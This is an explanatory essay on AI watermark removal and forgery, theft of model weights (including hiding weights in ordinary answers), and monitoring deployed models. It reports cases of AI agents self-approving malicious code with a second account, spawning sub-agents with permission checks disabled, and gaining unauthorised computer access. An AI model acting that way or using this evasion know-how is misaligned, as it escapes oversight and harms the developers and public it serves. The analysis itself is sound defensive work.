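People can misuse a downloaded model in private for as long as they like, but a fake photograph or a machine-written essay has no effect until somebody else sees it. A watermark gives the people who receive the fake a way to recognise it, provided the hidden signal has survived, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one.

Some attackers want to remove a watermark and others want to forge one. Making a watermark harder to remove often makes it easier to forge, so a provider can't prevent both attacks just by making the watermark stronger.

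### Counting green words

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described an early scheme that shows the principle. Before the model picks each token, the program does three things:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of all tokens, and a red list.
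3. It slightly raises the chances of every token on the green list.

The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the list for each position and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the score is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce, in standard deviations. One passage in the paper had 36 tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green each time. A human writer would use about 9 green tokens, but the passage contained 28. That gives a z of about 7.3, which chance would produce less than once in a trillion passages.

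In theory, a detector that flags every text with a z-score above 4 wrongly flags about 3 human texts in 100,000. If universities checked ten million honest essays, that would mean about 300 false accusations. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the real rate is higher because the z-score is only an approximation.

With half the vocabulary on the green list, the detector caught 98.4% of 200-token passages from a small model. The passages it missed were mostly predictable text. The model will nearly always write "Obama" after "Barack", for example, whichever list "Obama" is on.

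The average passage in that test had 159.5 green tokens, and the detection threshold was about 128. An attacker who doesn't know the lists and replaces one token disturbs two checks, because that token also determines the list for the next one. The chance of finding a green token at each disturbed check falls from about 80% to 50%, so each replacement removes about 0.6 green tokens on average. The attacker therefore needs about 53 well-spaced replacements to remove the mark, or a quarter of the passage. In a 1,000-token text with the same share of green tokens, it would take about 390. Making that many changes by hand would be tedious, but a program can easily paraphrase the whole text.

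### Google's tournament

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) presented SynthID-Text, which Google uses for its Gemini models. SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament. In a three-round tournament, for example, the model draws eight candidates according to its usual probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times. The watermarking key and the four preceding tokens determine each token's score, 0 or 1, for each round. The candidates compete in pairs, the higher score wins, and a random draw settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

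The detector recalculates the scores and averages them. Ordinary text averages 0.5. When the first round compares two different words, the winner scores 1 unless both score 0, so winners average 0.75. If the model is nearly certain of the next word, both candidates are the same and the average stays at 0.5.

SynthID-Text preserves the probability the model gave each word, averaged over the random scores, so quality should not suffer. Google compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers across nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. In Google's tests, SynthID-Text was also easier to detect than the best earlier methods, including the green lists.

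Claude now uses a version of the same system. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that light editing will probably leave some of the mark but a complete rewrite will remove it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists six older models whose text may not reliably carry the watermark, even before any editing, if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

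Goedecke (2026) argues in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that text is so compressed that a reader would notice any change made to embed a watermark. This is a fair objection to altering finished sentences, but SynthID-Text chooses among words the model might have written anyway. The title's claim is still roughly right for anyone willing to run the text through a paraphraser that adds no watermark of its own. Zhang and colleagues' proof that strong watermarks are impossible also supports this claim.

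*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes one neural network that makes invisible changes to a finished picture and another that detects them. Google tested a version for outside partners against 30 everyday changes, such as compression, rotation and phone filters. These were mostly changes that any shared picture might undergo by accident, rather than attacks. Google's detector missed fewer marked pictures than the published alternatives when every detector was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked ones. Gowal and colleagues call perfect security impossible and say they aimed to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

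### Strong marks help forgers

The easiest way to forge a watermark is to edit genuine AI text. If a watermark survives 50 replaced words, an attacker can change a few words in a chatbot's harmless answer to make it false or abusive, then show that the company's detector still detects the watermark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024) calls this piggyback spoofing. It is very hard to prevent because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

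The number of preceding tokens that determine each list creates a second trade-off. Using more tokens makes the watermark harder to forge, because a forger must learn more contexts, but easier to remove, because each edit disturbs more checks. The table shows this trade-off for the 200-token passage above, assuming a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an equally strong watermark in each case.

| Preceding tokens used | Checks disturbed by one edit | Edits needed to remove the mark | Possible contexts |
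|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 53 | 50,000 |
| 2 | 3 | about 35 | 2.5 billion |
| 4 | 5 | about 21 | 6 × 10^18 |

*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) also reports that a longer context makes a watermark harder to forge but less robust. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* found a similar problem with using several keys, which can make the watermark easier to remove.

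Forgers don't have to learn every context, though, because common ones account for much of a text. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) queried watermarked models and used the answers to estimate which words the mark favoured. For under $50, an attacker could then write new text that carried the mark, or remove the mark from real output much more reliably than by ordinary paraphrasing. The average success rate was over 80% for schemes that others had considered safe.

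Later attacks need even less material. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the secret key of another kind of scheme from a few samples. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trained models to forge six watermarks using only 100 pairs of human and watermarked text, with no access to a detector. A rate limit that stopped anyone from collecting 100 samples would make a chatbot useless, so rate limits can't protect the pattern from this kind of attack.

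*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* shows that forgers who learn a watermark from samples leave statistical traces, which a provider can look for. This defense is partial, because a piggyback forger starts with real output instead of learning from samples and so wouldn't leave traces of that kind.

People can also watermark human work by accident. Axios warned in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could cause them to be flagged as AI-written. Anthropic replies that proofreading leaves too few of Claude's own words for much of a signal, but confirms that translations carry the mark. A malicious person could therefore discredit a speech by publishing Claude's translation of it and then citing the watermark as evidence that AI wrote it. This wouldn't work with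 the speech's original wording, because a model that copies a text word for word has no choices to make.

### Removing marks from images

The NeurIPS 2024 competition "Erasing the Invisible" gave entrants 300 watermarked images in each of two tracks. In one track they knew the watermarking method but not its settings, and in the other they knew nothing about the watermark. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains that the organisers scored both the quality of the resulting images and the share that a detector still flagged, with the detector set to flag 0.1% of unmarked images.

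*Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025) describes a competition entry that placed fifth out of 65 and removed the watermark from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality. Four entrants ranked higher, so the success was not limited to one team. The result is less worrying for a company that keeps its system secret, because StegaStamp's code is public. Anyone can use it to watermark their own images and compare them with the originals, and the winners trained a network on such pairs.

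*Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) describes the two methods that UnMarker, a watermark-removal program from 2025, uses against different kinds of mark. One disturbs fine detail, where many watermarks are embedded. The other shifts groups of neighbouring pixels together to disrupt marks in larger textures. The paper proposes embedding both types of mark in each image, so that an attacker must remove both.

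According to *DeMark* (2026), which presents a rival attack, UnMarker noticeably lowers image quality and takes up to five minutes per image. Someone with one important fake can wait that long, but a spammer with 10,000 pictures would need up to 35 days on one machine.

Ordinary image models may be good enough for that spammer. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) asked general-purpose models to clean up images made from 100 prompts and marked with Tree-Ring. GPT-4o removed more marks than UnMarker, a specialised tool, when neither cropped the picture. When UnMarker also cropped away 10% of the picture, which anyone can do on a phone, it left 18% of the marks detectable, compared with 56% for GPT-4o.

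The results of 2026 mostly favour attackers:

- *MarkNull* (2026) attacked 20 pictures carrying Google's deployed SynthID mark and checked them through Gemini. The mark withstood one attack but failed badly against more advanced ones. With 20 pictures the exact rates mean little, since each one counts for five percentage points, but a failure on that scale isn't chance.
- *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) added a second watermark, which suppressed the first and left a valid new one in its place. A small classifier could also tell from a picture alone which scheme had marked it, so an attacker can pick the most suitable method automatically.
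- *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (2026) reports that one leaked marked image is enough both to remove and to forge several academic watermarks. After forgery, detectors accepted the fakes almost perfectly.

The removal attack in that last paper pushed the detectors' AUROC below 0.1, where guessing would give 0.5. This means the attacked pictures scored lower than pictures that had never been watermarked. A defender could therefore catch this attack by looking for unusually low scores, at least until attackers learned to stop earlier. The paper's own watermark resisted the same attacks, but defences often do well against attacks that nobody has adapted to them.

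A registry gives more durable protection against forgery. Gowal and colleagues suggest that a provider could store a compact description of every picture it generates and accept a mark as genuine only if the picture also matches a stored description. A forger then has to defeat both checks. *Image Watermarking With Memory Across Reissuance* (2026) builds on a similar idea, in which a copied mark can't create a new valid record unless the issuer authenticates it. Neither design stops removal, and storing descriptions of everything users make creates a privacy problem.

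### Practising against the detector

An attacker who edits a watermarked picture can see whether it still looks good, but not whether the watermark is gone. A public detector lets the attacker check. Suppose each edited version independently has a 10% chance of losing the watermark. Without a detector, an attacker who publishes one version succeeds 10% of the time. With 30 checks, the attacker has a 96% chance of finding one without the watermark. A limit of five checks reduces that chance to 41%.

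*No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* uses public detectors both to remove and to forge watermarks. As a defense, it proposes adding a little noise to the detector's score. The noise depends on the text, so an attacker can't cancel it by submitting the same text repeatedly and taking the average. The defense worked well against forgery. Publishing the detector itself is riskier, because the attacker can then check texts offline without limit and calculate which changes lower the score. Gowal and colleagues say removal is particularly easy against an open model.

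Anthropic offers its text detector only to selected groups, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and educational organisations, and to some business customers, so outsiders learn very little. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to find out whether Claude Fable 5.1 carried a watermark, using only prompts and answers. A published test found no watermark in any of ten configurations, although Anthropic says the model is marked. A redesigned test found that Fable's choice of words shifted with the preceding digits, by 0.57 compared with 0.07 and 0.12 for two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and an unmarked model from another company showed a shift just as large.

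Desyatirikov therefore called the result inconclusive. But after Anthropic watermarked the two comparison models, one of them showed a shift of the same size, which suggests that the test had detected the watermark. The secrecy that hinders attackers also makes it hard for others to check a company's claims.

Restricting access to the detector only helps against attackers who need it. A student can paraphrase an essay thoroughly without checking whether the watermark is gone, and RLSpoofer and DeMark work without any queries. But these attackers can't be certain they have succeeded, so they have to edit more than necessary to be safe, which may lower the quality of the text.

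The provider also has an unusual advantage, because it can change the detector after the attacker has published a picture. Gowal and colleagues say that they can update theirs continuously to deal with new attacks. A picture that passes the check today may fail it next year if some trace of the mark is left. Later detection could eventually expose a propaganda campaign, but it wouldn't help voters who saw a fake the day before an election.

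### What one removal achieves

An attacker who needs only a single high-stakes fake has to remove only one watermark. A forged video of a general announcing a surrender does its damage within hours, and the missing watermark may make it look authentic to people who misunderstand what the mark means. Anthropic warns that the lack of a mark doesn't show that a person wrote something. The forger can also avoid having to remove a watermark by using an open model that never adds one.

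A single removal barely matters when the goal is to estimate how much content is AI-generated. Suppose 30% of a million posts come from models that add watermarks, and users strip the mark from a tenth of those. The detector finds 95% of the rest and wrongly flags 0.1% of human posts. It therefore flags 25.7% of all posts, and anyone who knows the removal rate and the detector's error rates can work back to 30%. One more removal changes the count by about one post in a million. The estimate goes wrong only if many people remove marks and nobody knows how many.

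The same is true of labels for careless users, who mostly don't try to hide anything. Google had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025, so marking on a huge scale is practical. But that figure doesn't measure how many marks are still readable after people have cropped, filtered and reposted the pictures. Ordinary handling may be a bigger problem for this purpose than deliberate removal. Gowal and colleagues note that provenance data attached to a file often disappears by accident, which is a large part of the case for hiding a mark in the picture itself.

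### What the EU and California require

The European Union's AI Act has required new AI systems to mark their output since 2 August 2026, and older ones since 2 December. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can comply. According to Anthropic, about 190 organisations have signed it. The code calls for marks that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as technically feasible". IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, says no existing technique meets all four requirements.

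The Code deals with this by requiring companies to combine at least two techniques where one isn't enough, according to the law firm Freshfields, though one is enough for free-form text, which can't carry attached data. The main pair is digitally signed data attached to the file and an invisible watermark. A screenshot removes the signed data but not the watermark. The watermark is easier to forge, whereas nobody can practically forge the signature without the signing key.

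How much the two marks help depends on how a platform uses them. If the platform labels a picture as AI-made when it finds either mark, an attacker has to remove both, but a forger has to fake only one. If it requires both marks, an attacker has to remove only one, but a forger has to fake both. Labelling on either mark seems better for everyday use, with the signature given more weight when someone's reputation is at stake.

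California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day, 2 August, and covers image, video and audio services with more than a million monthly users (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The hidden mark it requires must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", in the wording CalMatters gives, to the extent technically feasible. The competition results suggest that few current watermarks would meet that standard without the feasibility qualification. Visible labels are optional for users. In August, Google began letting people turn off its visible watermark while keeping the invisible SynthID mark (Bonk, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*, 2026).

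Both sets of rules also push companies towards open detectors. California requires a public tool that accepts a file or a link and that other software can query, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The EU Code asks for free detection and, by 2 February 2027, a common way to direct each query to the right company's detector. These rules make it much easier for a newspaper to check a suspicious picture, but they also let attackers test their attempts on the detectors. Anthropic describes its restricted text detector as consistent with the Code, so the EU rules apparently allow some limits on access.

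From January 2027, BillSponsor's *California Assembly Bill 853* will require large online platforms to check what people post for standard provenance data. This should catch many careless users, because the check will no longer depend on a reader being suspicious. Sites that host AI models for download will also have to stop knowingly offering systems that don't add the required marks. That takes away one easy option for forgers, but anyone who has already downloaded such a system can keep using it.

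## Expert assessments of model-weight theft

A company can improve a watermark detector after a fake has appeared, but it cannot undo the theft of its model's weights. The thief still needs chips to run the model and has to know or work out its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. Both are far easier to get than a new model of the same quality.

Direct evidence about model-weight theft is scarce because researchers can't stage hundreds of thefts from a working AI company, and few real cases are public. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, reports that one leading model had irreversibly leaked, "and arguably two", citing incidents at Meta and Mistral. That is far too few to estimate how often attackers succeed. The public cases are probably also a poor sample, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the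 top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The evidence is therefore mainly what experienced people believe attackers can do, plus some engineering calculations. Outsiders can't check the secret cases behind those beliefs.

### Thirty-eight ways to get closer

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, and the rest included government security officials, security professionals from other industries and two specialists in insider threats. RAND then listed the methods a thief might use. A method was included if RAND found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public.

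The list has 38 methods in nine categories. They range from attacks on out-of-date software to bribery, tampering by suppliers and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

RAND warns that spending on one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, and that a company with otherwise excellent security can still lose its weights if a less protected copy exists somewhere. This seems to be a clear case of the asymmetry argument.

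But RAND counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. Most of the 38 methods therefore complete only part of a theft. A thief might get in through either a bribe or a software flaw, but must still find the weights, gain read access to them and copy a very large file out.

Suppose a theft has four stages, and at each stage the thief can try ten independent methods, each with a 10% chance of working. The thief has a 65% chance of passing each stage but only an 18% chance of passing all four. If the company closes half of the methods at every stage, those chances fall to 41% and about 3%. Closing only some of the methods therefore helps the defender a lot, provided that no single method gets the thief through every stage.

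RAND's experts also scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. Each score is for one operation against an average technology company with only basic security, so the scores don't show the odds of success against a leading AI company. RAND describes them as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a true average. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking. They differed much more about attacks using physical access, suppliers or human spies, and about what the most capable attackers can do, so the scores for those attackers are the least reliable.

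### Five levels of protection

RAND defined five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker. The upper levels also require several independent layers of security.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | 2 |
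| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | 8 |

RAND concluded in 2024 that reaching the fifth level was "currently not possible", because ordinary commercial products couldn't protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. To reach that level, a company would need specialised hardware, a completely isolated network for any weights not in use by customers, and probably help from national security agencies.

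If the eight layers failed independently and each missed 10% of attacks, together they would miss one in 100 million. But a state intelligence service looks for administrators to bribe and suppliers to compromise. If such an administrator or supplier gave it a way around all eight layers in one operation in 100, the overall failure rate couldn't fall below 1%, however many layers the company added.

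States also do well on Gaynor's test, which compares the cost of an attack with the value of what the attacker gains. RAND's example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to find or buy. A state that already has one can reuse it for very little. Hutchins and colleagues counted on such reuse to expose an attacker's tools. RAND acknowledges the risk of exposure, but it is small for an attacker whom victims rarely notice.

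The experts disagreed widely about states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The five levels look more precise than the opinions behind them. They are a sensible order in which to build defences, but there is much weaker support for believing that a company with all the SL4 measures would keep out a state agency.

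### What companies now promise

The AI evaluation organisation METR notes in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that every policy it reviewed commits the developer to securing the weights of its more worrying models against increasingly sophisticated attackers. This commitment means little unless the developer specifies which attackers it covers.

Anthropic introduced protections against non-state attackers in May 2025 and predicted that the first version would almost certainly be imperfect. Its Risk Report of August 2026 keeps roughly the same limits, according to a summary by the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of unknown software flaws. Two years after RAND's study, Anthropic says that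 no leading AI developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers, although it has commercial reasons to claim otherwise.

Anthropic's ten listed controls follow the logic of the kill chain by putting obstacles at different stages of a theft. Hardware security keys and checks on devices and locations make it harder to get in. Two people must approve access to the weights, and only approved programs may run. Limits on outgoing data make it harder to copy the weights out, and central monitoring checks for unusual activity throughout. Anthropic has redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, which may keep useful information from thieves but also prevents outsiders from judging how well the controls work.

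Anthropic expects preventing weight theft to get harder for three reasons. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which is another instance of the weakest-link problem. Attackers' tools are improving faster than defences. And as companies make it harder to misuse a model or copy it through its public interface, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison, the same substitution as in Schneier's safe.

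### Two terabytes at ten gigabytes a day

The size of the weights is the defender's best natural advantage. A leading model's weights can take up terabytes, whereas a password fits on a scrap of paper. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer 2 terabytes in about 27 minutes, but a thief who can send only 10 gigabytes a day without anyone noticing would need 200 days.

Those 200 days give the company time to discover the thief in some other way, such as through a routine audit or a tip. If the chance of discovery is 1% a day, the thief has a 13% chance of finishing. A thief stopped halfway has half a model, which is probably of little use. If the company has replaced the model by then, the other half may no longer be there to steal.

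The thief can shorten the transfer by rounding the model's weights, as developers often do to make a model cheaper to run. Rounding each number from 16 bits to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size but somewhat reduces the model's quality. The thief might also send data through several routes at once.

| Method | Days needed | Chance of finishing if discovery is 1% a day overall | Chance if it is 1% a day for each route |
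|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file, one route | 200 | 13% | 13% |
| Compressed file, one route | 50 | 61% | 61% |
| Whole file, ten routes | 20 | 82% | 13% |
| Compressed file, ten routes | 5 | 95% | 61% |

Extra routes help the thief only if defenders neither monitor each route nor add up the traffic across them. Compression helps in every case, so a traffic limit should be based on the size of the smallest version that a thief would still want, not the size of the full file.

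RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some considered them an extremely useful form of prevention that would hardly affect normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The arithmetic supports the first group as long as the thief has to use the network. It doesn't apply to someone who can carry the weights out on a storage drive, since a 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

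How tight the limit can be also depends on what the model is for. A model that serves millions of customers has to send out far more text than one used only by staff. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic has an internal model it doesn't plan to release. A company could put much stricter limits on a model like that without inconveniencing any customers.

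### The people who already have access

An insider can skip the first several steps of the kill chain. Experts of all kinds told RAND that employees were a major risk, but they disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to perhaps a few dozen, while others thought such a small group was unnecessary or unworkable.

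The number of people with access to the weights matters because a thief needs only one of them. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance of being willing to steal the weights in a given year. With 1,000 such people, there is a 63% chance that at least one is willing. With 30, it is 3%. If every access needs a second person's approval, theft requires two willing people. The chance of having at least two is 26% among 1,000 people and 0.04% among 30, and the two would still have to find each other. RAND also recommends software that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them, so that a company can limit how many people can copy the weights without stopping everyone else's research.

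Requiring a second person's approval works only if the approver is actually a different person. According to ai.rud.is, an AI agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project in July 2026, during AISI's testing of models with access to the live internet, and used another account it controlled to approve the change. Requiring two people, each with a physical security key, would be much harder to get around than requiring two accounts, which wouldn't have stopped the agent.

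Discovery can't be taken for granted either. Anthropic's August report also describes an employee who gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Nobody was logging that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out only because of the deletions. Anthropic thinks it was an accident but has no monitoring records to confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. An agent that only copied files would not have caused the deletions that alerted the company. The 1% daily chance of discovery in the table above could easily be zero in some parts of a company's systems.

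### Messages hidden in ordinary answers

A limit on outgoing data must still let a model's answers reach customers, and a thief could hide the weights in those answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a thief who controls the server that runs the model and has an accomplice among its users. When two words would fit equally well, the server picks one to signal a 0 or the other to signal a 1. The answers read normally, and the accomplice collects the bits.

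Their defence exploits the fact that the randomness in a model's answers isn't truly random. The server generates it from a starting number called a seed. Anyone who has the prompt, the seed and the weights can repeat the calculation and should get the same words. The system works in three steps:

1. A separate machine records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated server repeats the calculation for a random sample of answers.
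3. The security team investigates if the words differ in ways that honest errors can't explain.

Checking an answer costs less than writing it, because the model can evaluate all of its words at once. The company doesn't have to check every answer. If it checks one in 1,000 at random and the thief has altered 10,000, the chance that it checks none of the altered answers is less than one in 20,000. Sending a whole model would take far more than 10,000 answers, so the checkers will almost certainly see some altered ones, though recognising them is harder.

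Repeating a model's computation doesn't always produce the same answer, even when no one has tampered with it. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. When two words are almost tied, that is enough to change which one the model picks. In the experiments by Rinberg and colleagues, this affected about 2% of tokens. A thief can hide data in those tokens and hardly anywhere else. If each one offers a choice of two words, it carries one bit, so an answer of 500 tokens carries about ten bits. Sending out a terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits, would take 800 billion such answers.

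That estimate assumes, among other things, that the accomplice doesn't know the seeds. Rinberg and colleagues' main result is more cautious. For one 30-billion-parameter model, they cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5% of the original. By their calculation, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days, compared with about one day without the checks.

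The false-positive rate is less clear, since the abstract puts it below 1% and the main text at 0.01%. With 500-token answers, 1% would mean five false flags per answer, while 0.01% would mean one every 20 answers.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) examined how a company should turn such flags into an alarm. They first tried the simplest policy, raising the alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classifies as dangerous. This policy gave a false alarm in at least 98% of test runs without an attack and never caught a basic version of the attack. It failed because the method classifies a token as dangerous only if it is outside the model's eight top-ranked choices. The basic attack always picks tokens near the top of the list, while ordinary rounding errors sometimes produce one from further down. Rinberg and colleagues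 had deliberately left the alarm policy open, so this is a failure of one way of using their method.

The new method works like a gambler who bets that the server is cheating. The gambler starts with $1, multiplies it by 5.5 after each answer with a suspicious mismatch, and loses half of it after every other answer. If at most 10% of an honest server's answers contain such a mismatch, the bet against that server is fair at best, since 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The chance of ever turning $1 into $200 is then at most one in 200, however long the game lasts. The company can therefore check after every answer and raise the alarm at $200 without accumulating false alarms. If a thief makes half of the answers suspicious, the money reaches $200 after about ten answers.

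In tests on four models, the method caught the basic attack every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. A thief who knows the seeds can be harder to catch by altering only words that were almost tied with an alternative. On one model, the method always caught this attack within 250 answers at a rate of about 0.026 bits per token. On another, it never caught the attack, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest mismatches were so common that the altered words blended in.

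At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take more than 500 trillion tokens. Even if the thief controlled every server of a company that produced a trillion tokens a day, the theft would take about a year and a half. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit into fewer than 20 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that slow leaks of small secrets remain possible. Such a key could be valuable to someone who already had an encrypted copy of the weights.

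Hidden messages are therefore a poor way to steal a large model from a company that checks its answers properly. But this depends on an honest checking server, records that nobody can alter and a sample that the thief can't predict. It also assumes that the thief has no other way to send data, such as varying the time between answers. The system makes only this route harder, so the company still has to deal with the others. Rinberg and colleagues present it as a step from RAND's third security level to its fourth and as groundwork for the fifth.

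### AI attackers on practice networks

RAND sorted attackers partly by skill, on the assumption that skill is scarce. AI is making it less scarce. In December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest practice network AISI had built, as Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). AISI's account, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), adds that both models took over the simulated company in every completed run without human help, and that the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no deliberately planted way in, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never beaten it.

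At that price, failed attempts cost an attacker little. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. The test shows that current models can find and complete the steps of a difficult intrusion, but because the simulated company had no active defenders, it couldn't measure how often they would do so unnoticed. With a 5% chance of being caught at each of 50 steps, even an attacker who never made a technical mistake would finish only about 8% of the time.

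In July 2026 Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers because an outside company had misconfigured a test environment. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were running without their cyber safeguards for the test. These cases show that models' hacking skills can work outside simulations, but not that a model could get through the defences around a leading company's weights.

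*Cybersecurity AI* reports 23 matches in which two teams received identical vulnerable machines and each used one AI agent to attack and another to defend. Attackers broke in during 28.3% of the 46 attacks. Defenders repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of the 46 defences. They did so while keeping the service running in 23.9%, and while also keeping the attacker out for the whole match in 15.2%.

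The paper's conclusion of near-parity rests on the last two figures, and 23 matches are too few to settle it. For the 23.9% figure, the data are compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. The strictest measure, 15.2%, understates how often defenders kept attackers out, because it counts a defender who repaired nothing as a failure even if they were never breached. Of the 46 machines, 33 (72%) stayed free of intruders.

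The contests differ from weight theft in other ways too. The defenders started with full control of a single machine, the attackers knew only its address, and each match lasted 15 minutes. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model that is far weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra. Only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

The newer test had strong attackers but no defenders. The older one had defenders, but its attackers were weak and it allowed very little time. Neither required the attacker to move terabytes of data out of the network, the stage where a company protecting weights has its clearest advantage. In a more useful experiment, current models would attack and defend a large network for several weeks, and the attackers would have to steal a file of realistic size.

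### After the copy is out

A developer can cut off unauthorised access to a model but cannot recover stolen weights, as a near miss at Anthropic illustrates. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies used a flaw in a data collection platform to get an access key for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. They could use that model for about two weeks but never reached the weights. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to ai.rud.is.

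A company cannot recover a stolen copy of its model's weights, but it can close the route the thieves used before they return for the next model. It can also warn the government and others who may have to deal with attacks that use the stolen model. Prosecution may deter some criminals, though probably not a foreign intelligence service.

A stolen model loses value over time. Across language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a sequel to RAND's earlier study. If that rate continued and computing prices stayed the same, a model that cost $200 million to train could be matched two years later for $25 million. A theft that takes 200 days therefore yields a less valuable model than one that takes an afternoon.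 This offers some reassurance to a company worried about its competitors, but less if the model can help someone carry out a devastating attack in the first few months.

The same trend gives thieves another target, because much of the improvement comes from algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper to train. A rival with plenty of chips could steal these insights and train its own model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain them, and the experts they consulted rated methods that rely on people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. An employee may give away an important idea in a conference talk or a casual conversation. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this, because an idea that took years to develop may fit into a few sentences.

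## Monitors and detection after the fact in deployed systems

Someone who can't steal a model may still be able to misuse it through the company's service. Every request there leaves a record, and the company can act even after an attack has begun to work.

### From the first flag to a ban

A monitor can be slower than a filter, so it can use a slower model, compare a message with what the same user asked last week, or pass it to a person. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, point out that some checks are too slow or expensive to run while a model is writing its answer but can run afterwards. The drawback is that the user already has the answer by then.

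A typical case goes through five steps.

1. A classifier flags a message, or an investigator notices an odd pattern.
2. Reviewers read more of the account's history and look for other accounts with the same payment method, internet address or timing.
3. The company bans the accounts.
4. It repairs the weakness, often by training its classifiers on the new examples.
5. It warns victims, other companies and the authorities.

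Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators found them, and the company then updated its classifiers to detect the riskiest kinds of users.

A monitor that misses nearly every harmful message can still catch a user who sends many of them. If it has an independent 2% chance of detecting each one, a user who sends ten has an 18% chance of being detected, and a user who sends 200 has a 98% chance. Automated jailbreaks that need hundreds of thousands of queries are therefore much easier to detect than a person who asks a few careful questions. But false alarms also add up over many messages.

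### Why most alarms are false

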